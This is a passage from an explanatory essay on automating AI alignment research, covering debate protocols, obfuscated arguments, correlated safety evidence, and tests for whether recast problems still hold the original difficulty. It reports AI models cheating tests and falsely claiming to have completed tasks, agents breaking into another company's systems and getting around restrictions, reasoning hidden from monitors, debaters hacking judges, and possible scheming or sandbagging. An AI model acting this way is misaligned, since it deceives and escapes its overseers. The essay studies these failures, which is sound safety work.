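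Splitting the judgement also shows where more work would help. Rerunning the code a third time would add almost nothing, but testing the model on programs with planted weaknesses would give direct evidence about the last claim.

### Debate and the disputed step

A long program could require thousands of claims, far more than anyone has time to check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems find the part worth checking. Both systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave more true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. They hope that systems trained on this game will learn to be honest, because lying is harder than refuting a lie.

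*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work for code. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a particular function returns the wrong value. The first traces the function's steps and cites a software library's documentation. The second replies that the program uses a version of the library that differs from the documentation. The judge then has to check only the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

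The formal result behind debate uses the same narrowing. Suppose Alice claims there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range. If her two counts add up to 173, at least one is wrong, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. After ten halvings, Alice is making a false claim about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test. For a range of about a billion numbers, thirty halvings are enough.

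To generalize this, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time doesn't grow exponentially as questions get longer. They prove that with optimal play and a polynomial number of turns, debate can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Without debate, the same judge could only check answers to questions in NP, the class of problems whose answers come with a short proof.

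Optimal play may require far more computation than any real system has, and Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments analogies. In their one small experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that could see only a few of them. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent when it saw six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent when it saw four.

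### Flaws that neither side can find

In the prime-counting example, Bob needs to know which half is wrong. Suppose instead that Alice claims a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible values of its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know one of her ten claims is false. But nobody knows a fast way to find the factors of such a number, so Bob can't tell which claim to attack. If he picks a range at random, he will probably pick one where Alice is right.

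This is the obfuscated arguments problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that is false but hard to refute, because neither debater has enough computing power to find the flaw. In this example Bob could show the judge the quick test, but in other debates he may have only a general sense that the conclusion is wrong. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after people debating physics questions ran into it.

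One way to avoid this problem is to stop splitting claims. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest side can win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. However, debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can judge. For a large program, this would mean explaining every part of the code in advance.

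The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, keeps the splitting but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
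4. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true and add that exactly one is false. This is consistent with his view that the number isn't prime. Alice might pick a range and say that his 90 per cent is too low. If the judge could settle the claim at that point, Alice would gain 0.1 nine times out of ten and lose 0.9 the other time. Her average gain would be zero, because she can't find out which claim is false either.

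An honest Alice can still win. If Bob assigns low probabilities to true claims, he must eventually correct himself or face the human judge. Because the stakes rise, Alice then gains more than she lost earlier.

### What the guarantee assumes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided several conditions hold with high enough probability. The most important condition is stability, which means that small errors in the subclaims have a small effect on the main claim. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. The majority would disappear only if at least a quarter of those studies were wrong. If each study has at most a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4 per cent chance of disappearing, however the errors are related. By contrast, a proof with 100 steps that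 each have a 1 per cent chance of error is certain to fail if the errors are related so that exactly one step is always wrong.

There are other conditions too:

- Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her own argument. This excludes conclusions she reached by recognising patterns and can't break down.
- Each round has only a few subclaims. The proof's limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of subclaims. This is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten.
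- Bob has access to the same knowledge as Alice. Irving explains in a discussion of the protocol that a much stronger Alice could use arguments that Bob can't defend against.
- People judge the last step correctly. A bias that all judges share would enter the result.

If Alice's argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it even when it is correct. A developer would then lose some true answers without being misled by false ones, which is a sensible way for a safety method to fail but makes it less useful. Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it solved the examples in her original post, where the difficulty was accepting honest arguments that look just like obfuscated ones. She also pointed out that stability excludes any argument where errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step.

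The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses each subclaim's overall probability. Three of the present authors found and fixed the error.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* uses a debate protocol as one part of a larger decomposition. According to its summary, a developer would need debate, evidence that the model isn't holding back during training, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and good human input. Together with continued training while the model is in use, these are supposed to make it sufficiently aligned where the stakes are low. The parts are still hard, but each is a more definite research problem than "make the model honest". The UK AI Security Institute based a research agenda on the gaps in the safety case.

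### Experiments with human and AI judges

Most debate experiments test the simpler question of whether a weak judge reaches the right answer more often after hearing both sides. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate.

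| Judges and protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, one adviser arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| People, debate with weighted voting | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The improvement for human judges is statistically significant, but 57.6 per cent is far too low for a safety decision when guessing would get 50 per cent right. The debate group also started ten points below the group with one adviser, so some of its gain may be a return towards the average. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that change isn't statistically significant. Barnes has argued that experiments should use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and should test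 whether they reach the right answer very reliably instead of whether they beat a baseline.

The results for AI judges were mixed, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a possible reason. They had one model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, a critic agree or disagree with each solution, and a weaker model judge it. Unlike Carro and colleagues, they didn't require any model to defend a position. In three of five pairings, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher, depending on the models and the prompt, when it saw the critic's response as well as the solver's. In the other two, the critic made no difference. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

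In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but Elasky and colleagues suggest a useful test before relying on debate, which is whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Developers need known correct answers to compare the critic with the judge, so for fuzzy questions they would have to assume that results from crisp questions carry over.

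They also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is useful for anyone who wants a quick check on an AI researcher's work. It also means the experiment provides little evidence about the many-turn debates for which Irving and colleagues proved their theorem, since the judge could see the whole solution from the start.

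Training systems on debate is a harder test, because the debaters can learn to exploit the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) studies training in which an AI judge supplies the reward. One of its prompts is for a debater who must lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, inventing errors if necessary. Carro and colleagues describe the study as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with the standard method. They also cite work by Wells and colleagues in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters learned to hack the judge.

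In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters as a prover and an estimator on questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, and the prover hardly changed. In one transcript, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50 per cent.

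Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn from them, and think scale alone doesn't explain it. The evidence for this is weak. Their models were very small, and they trained the estimator on labels from a stronger model instead of the protocol's rewards. They also kept the debates shallow and didn't test obfuscated arguments. The experiment shows that small models struggle to play the game at all, which leaves open whether larger ones would play it honestly.

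### When correct parts give a wrong whole

Debate directs the judge's attention to a faulty part, but an overall safety assessment can be wrong even when every part is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new AI agent isn't scheming. Each may state its own uncertainty correctly, but if all ten rely on the same wrong theory of how agents behave, they can all mislead in the same direction.

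The following numbers are invented to illustrate the size of the effect. Suppose each of ten studies comes out favourable with probability 0.8 if a model is safe and 0.4 if it isn't. A favourable result is then twice as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one, so ten independent favourable results favour safety by 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an assumption behind all ten studies is false. In that case, each study comes out favourable with probability 0.8 whether the model is safe or not. For a safe model, the probability of ten favourable studies is still 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107. For an unsafe model, it is

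0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.0108.

The ratio is now about 10 to 1. If the developer began with even odds, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 9 per cent, rather than the 0.1 per cent they would get by treating the studies as independent.

| Evidence, all favourable | Odds in favour of safety |
|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 1,024 to 1 |
| Ten studies with a 10% chance that their shared assumption fails | About 10 to 1 |
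| A hundred such studies | About 10 to 1 |
| Ten such studies and one that doesn't need the assumption | About 20 to 1 |
| Ten such studies, after other work cuts the chance of failure to 1% | About 91 to 1 |

Ninety more studies of the same kind barely change the odds, while one study that doesn't need the assumption doubles them. This matters for automated research because AI agents can produce the ninety studies with very little effort. The most valuable work in this example is testing the assumption.

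Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations. AI agents share weights, training data and training pressures. Human reviewers share biases. Studies share methods, concepts and assumptions. Some of these links are easy to spot, such as two papers using the same interpretability technique, but others aren't. Comparing studies two at a time may also miss a dependence among three or more. For example, if someone tosses two fair coins and records whether they match, any two of the three results are independent, but together they determine the third.

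The links can also change suddenly. Many studies may have disregarded the possibility that an agent could manipulate its own training. If a future agent learned to do this, all of those studies would become unreliable at once.

Carro and colleagues observed something similar in panels of AI judges. When the judges were copies of the same model, outnumbered judges were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. In more diverse panels, the opposite was true. None of the tested ways of combining judges significantly improved accuracy, even with more judges.

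### Ways to recombine correlated evidence

Bowkis and colleagues think existing oversight protocols don't handle correlated uncertainty satisfactorily. Prover-estimator debate partly helps, because Bob can state how subclaims depend on one another. But even ten studies in one round would take an extreme amount of computation under the proof's limit, and Bob could only add a general allowance for a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) show in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that stable arguments exist given enough independent pieces of evidence. They leave open whether a judge who sees three pieces of evidence can tell if they are independent, which is much the same problem.

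An explicit map of the dependences would help people look for shared assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which some methods for building safety cases already use. Such a network represents claims and assumptions as points, draws links between those that affect one another, and attaches probabilities to the links. The example above would make a very simple network, with one assumption linked to ten studies. Drawing it lets critics see the 10 per cent figure and dispute it, though the network can't include a link that nobody has thought of.

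Another option is to base the assessment on fewer results. An AI agent could pick out the most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification", in which an agent runs a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent reads only these studies and tries to predict the original research's conclusions. The more accurate its predictions, the higher the new studies score. People would have much less to check. But if the original studies share a false assumption, the new ones could score well by reproducing its consequences, so people would still have to test the assumption separately.

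Bowkis and colleagues tested none of these remedies. The experiments on debate and critiques tested judgements about single questions, and the voting experiments combined several opinions on one question, so neither set of experiments shows how well anyone can combine many related studies into one estimate.

They suggest testing this by giving AI agents sets of correlated events with known outcomes and seeing how well the agents predict those outcomes. In the invented example, an agent that started from even odds and multiplied the ten results as though they were independent would expect to be wrong about once in a thousand cases, but would actually be wrong about once in eleven.

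## Testing whether the original difficulty has been lost

Combining studies correctly is little use if they answer a different question from the one the developer asked. A team can solve a recast problem completely, with a valid proof or a perfect score, and make no progress on the original. This can happen in at least five ways, and several can affect the same recast problem.

### How a solution can miss the problem

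A definition can contain the hard part of the original problem. Suppose a team calls a monitor "adequate" if it stops every action the developer would regret, then proves that an AI system with an adequate monitor never does anything the developer regrets. The proof takes one line, and nobody has learned how to build an adequate monitor. Real examples are harder to spot because the definitions are longer. Assuming that the hard part is solved isn't necessarily a mistake. If the team states the assumption separately, as *Shutdown Safety Valves* does with its assumption that the AI pursues shutdown, other people can work on it. They are less likely to notice the unsolved problem if it is inside a definition.

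Recasting can also remove an adversary from the problem. If a camera misses 1 per cent of events in a room at random, two independent cameras would both miss only one event in 10,000. A second camera therefore protects well against random misses, but an AI system that can switch off one camera can probably switch off both. In a similar example from *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes a newcomer to eliciting latent knowledge who realises that a system could tamper with the sensors people rely on, which would make failures undetectable and leave researchers nothing to learn from. She sees no way to start on this, so she turns to an easier version, perhaps by adding an assumption and claiming that the problem is impossible without it.

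Recast problems often use weak systems in place of strong ones. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the misalignment developers have met so far has been the easy version because people could verify it. The models wrote down their misaligned reasoning, made little effort to hide it, and misbehaved in invented scenarios. Fixing such a model doesn't show that the same method would work on one that hides its misbehaviour well. Written reasoning may already be getting less revealing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

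A reader replying to Hubinger thinks today's systems do provide evidence about the hard parts, because the methods that produced them have shown that intelligence doesn't always look like ruthless optimization. This is a reason to think the hidden version is less likely, but it doesn't show that a fix for the visible version would work on the hidden one.

A proxy can stop tracking its target once somebody optimises for it. In an invented example, one proposed method in 20 makes a model more honest and scores 80 on a benchmark, one in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the benchmark and scores 95, and the rest score 50. A team that tries 10 methods and keeps the highest scorer has about a 40 per cent chance of ending up with a real improvement. With 100 methods, the chance rises to 90 per cent. With 5,000, it drops below 1 per cent, because at least one method will almost certainly exploit the flaw.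 A benchmark that is good enough for a small search can therefore mislead in a large one, and AI agents make large searches easy to run.

Finally, researchers may choose a question because they can check the answer. In Wentworth's example, Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets small but tangible results, and carries on with his funders' support. If this happens often enough, most researchers end up working on whatever produces results, even if nobody decided those questions were the important ones. Automated research would probably strengthen the effect, since agents with a score to improve can help much more with work like Bob's than with work like Alice's.

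Wentworth assumes that most alignment researchers are in Bob's position, but concedes that the easy questions could be the right ones. In a critical review below the essay, a reviewer argues that much of what he complains about is researchers correctly prioritizing tractable problems. Nobody can settle this for a whole field at once, but a team can test whether its own recast problem still contains the original difficulty.

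### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

For some questions, the decisive test is too dangerous to run. Charlie Griffin calls these "unsafe to verify" tasks in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note for colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. Griffin describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. Giving a new drug to a patient shows directly whether it works, but the patient may die if it doesn't. Testing it in a petri dish is safe but may not predict what it will do in a body.

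Research on making models more capable has a milder form of the same trade-off. In Griffin's example, a document on company culture is hard to score, but a company can adopt it and see what happens to profits. Similarly, a good idea for improving a model eventually leads to better benchmark results. Companies can move gradually from cheap, indirect tests to direct ones that carry more financial and legal risk, and even an irresponsible company might learn something from several failures. Griffin claims only that the feedback used to build more capable models is fairly safe, not that the models themselves are.

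The direct test of alignment would be to deploy a superhuman AI that might be misaligned and see whether it causes a catastrophe. If it did, developers couldn't adjust its weights and try again. They could instead ask human evaluators whether alignment research looks good, but optimising for the evaluators' approval would reward research that only looks good. A comment on *Anti-Slop Interventions* quotes Wentworth's description of a possible result, in which a lab acts on something that only looked like a solution, lets its AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late.

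Griffin concludes that automated alignment research could fail even if alignment is solvable in principle, because capabilities research would keep its advantage in safe feedback. This argument depends on little middle ground existing between safe proxies and catastrophe, but there is some. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, while attempting difficult security problems in an evaluation. OpenAI later built a test based on the incident, so it got direct feedback from a real failure. But the incident was unplanned, and OpenAI could learn from it because its staff could still contain the agents. Griffin's argument is strongest for systems that people couldn't contain.

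### Errors that reviewers miss

People can miss errors even in results they are able to check. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to be harder to notice in research by AI agents than in human research, even if the agents don't sabotage the work.

The main concern is optimisation pressure. Developers train agents on human approval, so the agents learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and may keep making the ones reviewers miss. To take invented numbers, suppose reviewers catch 90 per cent of obvious errors and 20 per cent of subtle ones. If a group of human researchers makes 50 of each, 45 errors survive review. If an agent makes 20 obvious errors and 60 subtle ones, it makes fewer errors in total but 50 survive, so its research is more accurate than the humans' before review and less accurate after it.

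Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The file called scheming_test.py was an easy example. Bowkis and colleagues add that models can recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test written by one model might reveal its origin to another through wording that seems ordinary to a person. Later, agents may rely on concepts people can't follow at all, in which case reviewers couldn't identify the errors however carefully they looked. The volume of research makes all of this worse, because people who have to review a lot of papers quickly tend to catch fewer mistakes. (Errors that many studies share are a separate problem, which arises when someone combines the results.)

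Bowkis and colleagues cite results for two models released in 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card attributes the GPT-5.5 figure to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. On the same task, Apollo measured 7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 10 per cent for GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of covert action, so the increase was limited to a task that could not be completed.

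Other results are mixed. According to *Reward Hacking*, a set of unofficial notes on an Anthropic report, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5 per cent of impossible coding problems, and on 20 per cent when the prompt discouraged cheating. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, the model tended more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra then did much better. In the test based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a planted target outside its assignment in 55.4 per cent of cases at maximum reasoning effort, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48 per cent for Sol.) Sol also misrepresented its coding work about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI chose unusually difficult cases for these tests, so the rates are not estimates for normal use.

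The figures show that some models, when they can't do a task, produce output that would mislead a reviewer who didn't know the task was impossible. They don't measure how often reviewers miss errors, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and could easily recognise a false claim of success. Bowkis and colleagues propose a more direct experiment, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with an agent's help. Until someone runs this experiment, their claim that AI errors are harder to spot rests mostly on argument.

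### When a simplified problem is still worth solving

The best reply to these worries is that sciences routinely make progress on simplified problems. Hubinger believes the hard parts of alignment are still ahead, but he wants more work on model organisms, in which researchers plant flaws and then test and improve remedies for them. He suspects developers' strongest evidence for the safety of a training set-up will eventually come from testing it on these models first.

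A partial result can also be useful without being a small version of the solution. It may rule out an approach, as when an example with one button and some machinery showed, without a superhuman AI, that utility indifference doesn't meet all five requirements. It may also expose a missing concept, as when people debating physics questions ran into obfuscated arguments.

As with toy models in general, a success on a recast problem needs more support than a failure. Simplifying a problem is fairly safe when researchers can put back what they left out and observe what happens. For example, a physicist who ignores air resistance can later drop a feather, measure the error in the prediction, and add the missing force.

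Bowkis and colleagues compare how well physics and psychology correct their mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether, a hypothetical medium for light waves, but physicists abandoned it after Michelson and Morley's experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physics corrects such mistakes well because its hypotheses are easy to test. Correction has worked less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test.

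Alignment researchers can put some missing features back, for example by replacing a small model's mistakes with human ones or repeating an experiment on a larger model. But they can't safely add a superhuman system that is trying to deceive them. For a feature like that, the reply holds only if a well-supported theory explains why the result should extend to the original problem. Without such a theory, the result may still be good science, but a developer shouldn't use it to make a decision that depends on the missing feature.

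### Tests a reader can apply

A team can go through the list of features missing from the restatement and ask whether the solution would still work if each one came back. It can also check whether each technical term in the restatement refers to something that could be measured or calculated for a real system. If a term doesn't, its definition may contain the hard part. Somebody on the team needs to know the original problem well enough to make these checks. Hubinger warns that people who do no research on the hard parts of alignment themselves won't know what they are building an automated researcher for, and can't tell it how well it is doing.

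The next step is to look for a trivial solution that passes, such as giving the same answer every time, refusing every request or copying the labels. A model could pass OpenAI's test with planted targets by giving up at once, because it would never attack anything and so would do as well as Astra. Astra solved 1.3 per cent of the assigned tasks legitimately, so it didn't always give up, though the number is small.

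A model can also pass a test by recognising that it is being tested. In the same experiment, Astra often reasoned about whether the task was deliberately impossible. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a model will be graded or monitored "metagaming", and compares tests that provoke it to tests the model saw during training. OpenAI warns that a rate of zero doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use. A LessWrong review, also titled *GPT-6 Astra*, goes further and argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat some of the improved behaviour as good news rather than a warning sign.

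A method that researchers already know to be bad should get a bad score. For a new formal version of the shutdown problem, one could test utility indifference. If the new definition accepts it, the definition has probably lost the requirement that new systems also obey shutdown commands. For an honesty benchmark, one could test the label-predicting model. It helps to try several bad methods with different faults, because a check may catch one fault and miss another. A good score for any of these methods shows that something is wrong, but bad scores show only that the check meets a minimum standard.

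The most informative test, and the one that takes the most work, is to build a series of versions of the problem, each closer to the original, and find where the results stop carrying over. For the honesty problem, a series might start with a small model's mistakes, move on to non-experts' mistakes on questions that experts can answer, and then use completed research whose results came out after the model's training data ends. Each version should change only one feature where possible. If the supervisor, the subject and the size of the model all change at once and the method stops working, researchers can't tell which change caused the failure.

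OpenAI's comparison of its two models provides a rough example, although OpenAI didn't design it as a series.

| Setting | Misbehaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest security tasks, with planted targets | Attacking a planted target | 55.4% | 0% | 100% |
| Professional tasks that run into a restriction | Trying to get around it | 64% | 19% | 70% |
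| Realistic workplace tasks, with the default rules on asking for approval | Any unintended harmful outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% | About 63% |
| Simulated continuations of 54,218 real coding tasks | Actions a user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% | 53% |

The improvement gets smaller as the tests come closer to ordinary use. The rows count different things, so the comparison is rough, but someone who saw only the top row might think OpenAI had eliminated the problem. In the simulation, Astra received more flags than Sol for one kind of misbehaviour, searching for credentials. The simulation also differs somewhat from real use. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting an evaluation in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.76 per cent in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models.

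The team can also ask the person who posed the original question what a full solution to the recast version would change. A good answer is a specific decision or next step, such as no longer reviewing a certain kind of program. "It would be useful progress" is less reassuring, since Wentworth lists this among the things people tell themselves after avoiding a hard problem. The team should ask before it has results, while nobody has a reason to defend or dismiss them. The person who posed the question may also unreasonably reject every checkable version. Their objection is more useful if the team asks them which feature is missing and what version would include it.

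### The tests applied to three recast problems

The table below applies these tests to ARC's estimation contest, PGR and the misbehaviour benchmarks.

| Test | Estimation contest | PGR | Misbehaviour benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with the honesty problem's feature list | Almost everything is missing, including hidden knowledge and the label-predicting rival | Hidden knowledge and a weak form of the rival remain; researchers have the missing labels, and the mistakes aren't human | Real models under pressure remain; misleading silence and failures that nobody can recognise are missing |
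| Look for a cheap solution | Fitting a program to the public networks works until the organisers use new ones | Extracting answers from the server, or keeping the luckiest of many runs | Evading questions or refusing requests, unless separate checks catch it |
| Try a method known to fail | Sampling, which ARC wants to beat, did well in Phase 1 and badly in Phase 2 | A student that copies all its supervisor's mistakes scores 0, as it should | Training against a single benchmark can raise that score without helping on others, so one benchmark isn't enough |
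| Move closer to the original | Existing methods get worse in deeper networks; trained networks are mostly untested | Results were weaker on coding, and one method showed no clear gain on a production model | Gains carried over to new benchmarks and larger models, but were much smaller for deception in open-ended audits |
| Ask what a full solution would change | ARC could move on to trained networks; no decision about using a model would change | Developers would have methods worth trying on questions nobody can answer, but no proof that they work there | Developers could reduce failures they already know about |
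| Reasonable use | A first step in a longer programme | Rejecting methods that fail even when answers are available | Fixing known failures, with other evidence for unknown ones |

The feature list for honesty is a hard standard for the contest, which ARC designed for a narrower purpose. The benchmarks do best on the last two tests partly because they address a more modest question. Developers can already use the benchmark results to make a model lie less under pressure, but none of the three helps them much in finding out whether the model would deceive people in a way nobody has thought of.

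PGR keeps only part of the original difficulty. Using a supervisor whose mistakes are more like a human's would restore one missing feature, and researchers could do this before solving the rest of the problem.

### When to stop or recast again

A team should stop using a score as evidence if a method it knows to be bad scores about as well as the best one. It should also recast the problem if each repair to the check leads to another shortcut. A few repairs are normal, but if they continue and scores on a separate test don't improve, the agents are probably learning about the check rather than the original problem.

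When results stop carrying over at some point in a series, the next version of the problem should start there. Suppose a supervision method works with random mistakes and fails with human ones. Testing it on more datasets with random mistakes would add successes but no new information about the failure. The team should make human mistakes the main subject, even though its scores will fall at first. Funders and managers need to expect that drop, or they will reward the team for staying with the easier version.

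A team need not stop just because a method fails. If every method fails on a recast problem that keeps the features that matter, the team has found a good version of the problem and should probably continue. It has a stronger reason to stop if the person who posed the question says that even a perfect solution would change nothing, and the work has no other use.

Sometimes researchers can't safely restore the missing feature, such as a system's ability to prevent people from correcting it. More versions may narrow the gap, but the last step remains untested, and the team should say so to whoever makes the decision. The developer can then choose an approach that doesn't depend on that step. For the model that reports on programs, this could mean keeping the human review.

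## Whether checkable progress helps with the remaining conceptual work

Even good recasting leaves some questions unanswered. Someone still has to decide whether a definition of deception covers the cases that matter, or how far evidence about today's models applies to their successors. Work on checkable problems would be more valuable if its results also helped AI systems answer these questions reliably, as Carlsmith argued in April 2025 that they could.

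### Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, they only need to see whether a number has improved. In ordinary science, they also have to judge whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. These questions are fuzzier, but new data and mathematical checks correct many of the mistakes. People have to evaluate conceptual research mostly by thinking and arguing about it, because data and mathematical checks give them little help. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, where disagreements tend to persist.

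This definition doesn't depend on how original or abstract the thinking is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. He does count much of formalization, even when it leads to a theorem, because no proof can show that a definition captures the idea behind it.

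His argument has five steps:

1. People can evaluate empirical and formal alignment research fairly well, so they have a good chance of automating it at the level of the best human researchers.
2. They can then do a huge amount of it, because experiments on AI models run at computer speed and researchers can inspect and change every part of a model.
3. They use much of this research to improve their ways of evaluating AI systems and their work.
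4. With better evaluation, they can get AI systems to do conceptual research safely at the same level.
5. These systems help people align more capable successors.

The argument depends mostly on step 3. Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it, and notes that people usually do both. A detective may believe an alibi because it is detailed and consistent, but this relies on the suspect being unable to invent such a story. A superintelligence could invent one easily. People need to know more about whoever produced a piece of work when the work itself is harder to judge.

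Research on scalable oversight helps people judge the work itself. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the model's help. In subjects closer to conceptual research, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether readers who missed them can find them with AI assistance. Carlsmith also suggests simulating a small civilization and having AI systems predict its future, which researchers could check by running the simulation.

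Other research would help people understand the process better. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They could train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2 to get some evidence of how it would do on level 3. Research on transparency might eventually show what a model is trying to do. If people knew that a model was doing its best to answer correctly, they would have a reason to trust its answers even when they couldn't judge them.

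### What the argument takes for granted

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely, but says they could easily fail. His argument depends on at least four premises.

| Premise | His reason for accepting it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| People can build a safe automated researcher without major conceptual advances, or can make those advances largely by themselves | Developers could automate physics without doing much physics | The case for trusting such a researcher is partly conceptual and may need ideas nobody has yet |
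| Better ways to evaluate AI work also help with conceptual work | Analytic philosophers agree fairly well on what counts as good work, even when they disagree about the answers | Oversight methods may not stretch far enough |
| The AI systems aren't scheming, or people can detect it or get good work from them anyway | Developers can look for scheming with behavioural tests and transparency tools | A scheming system could behave well in the tests and hold back its best ideas |
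| People have enough time, data, computing power and staff | He offers no strong reason and calls this risk extremely serious | AI capabilities advance before the research is finished |

The second premise looks the most doubtful. Carlsmith himself doubts that a large team of average online workers could judge a new result in string theory, even if someone divided the task into small parts and AI systems debated each one. Experts might have the same trouble with research well beyond their own level. He replies that the immediate goal is only to evaluate research at the level of the best human researchers, which should be much easier. That reply is reasonable for string theory, but people already have trouble evaluating each other's conceptual work on alignment. He cites a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing over whether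 to believe him or Paul Christiano.

More research might resolve some of this disagreement, since the field is young. But if it doesn't, people choosing training data for an automated conceptual researcher would also have to choose whose judgement it should learn.

### Hidden assumptions in ordinary science

John Wentworth and Carlsmith debated the argument in the comments on the essay. Their comments appear on two pages of the forum LessWrong, *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies* and *All of Joe Carlsmith's Comments + Replies*.

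Wentworth objects that ordinary science already relies on conceptual work. He wanted to know how quickly neurons reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after releasing them, and found estimates of about 1 millisecond and about 10 milliseconds. He believes the lower estimate comes from measuring how quickly the molecules leave the gap between two neurons and assuming that they leave by reabsorption. He thinks most of them drift away instead.

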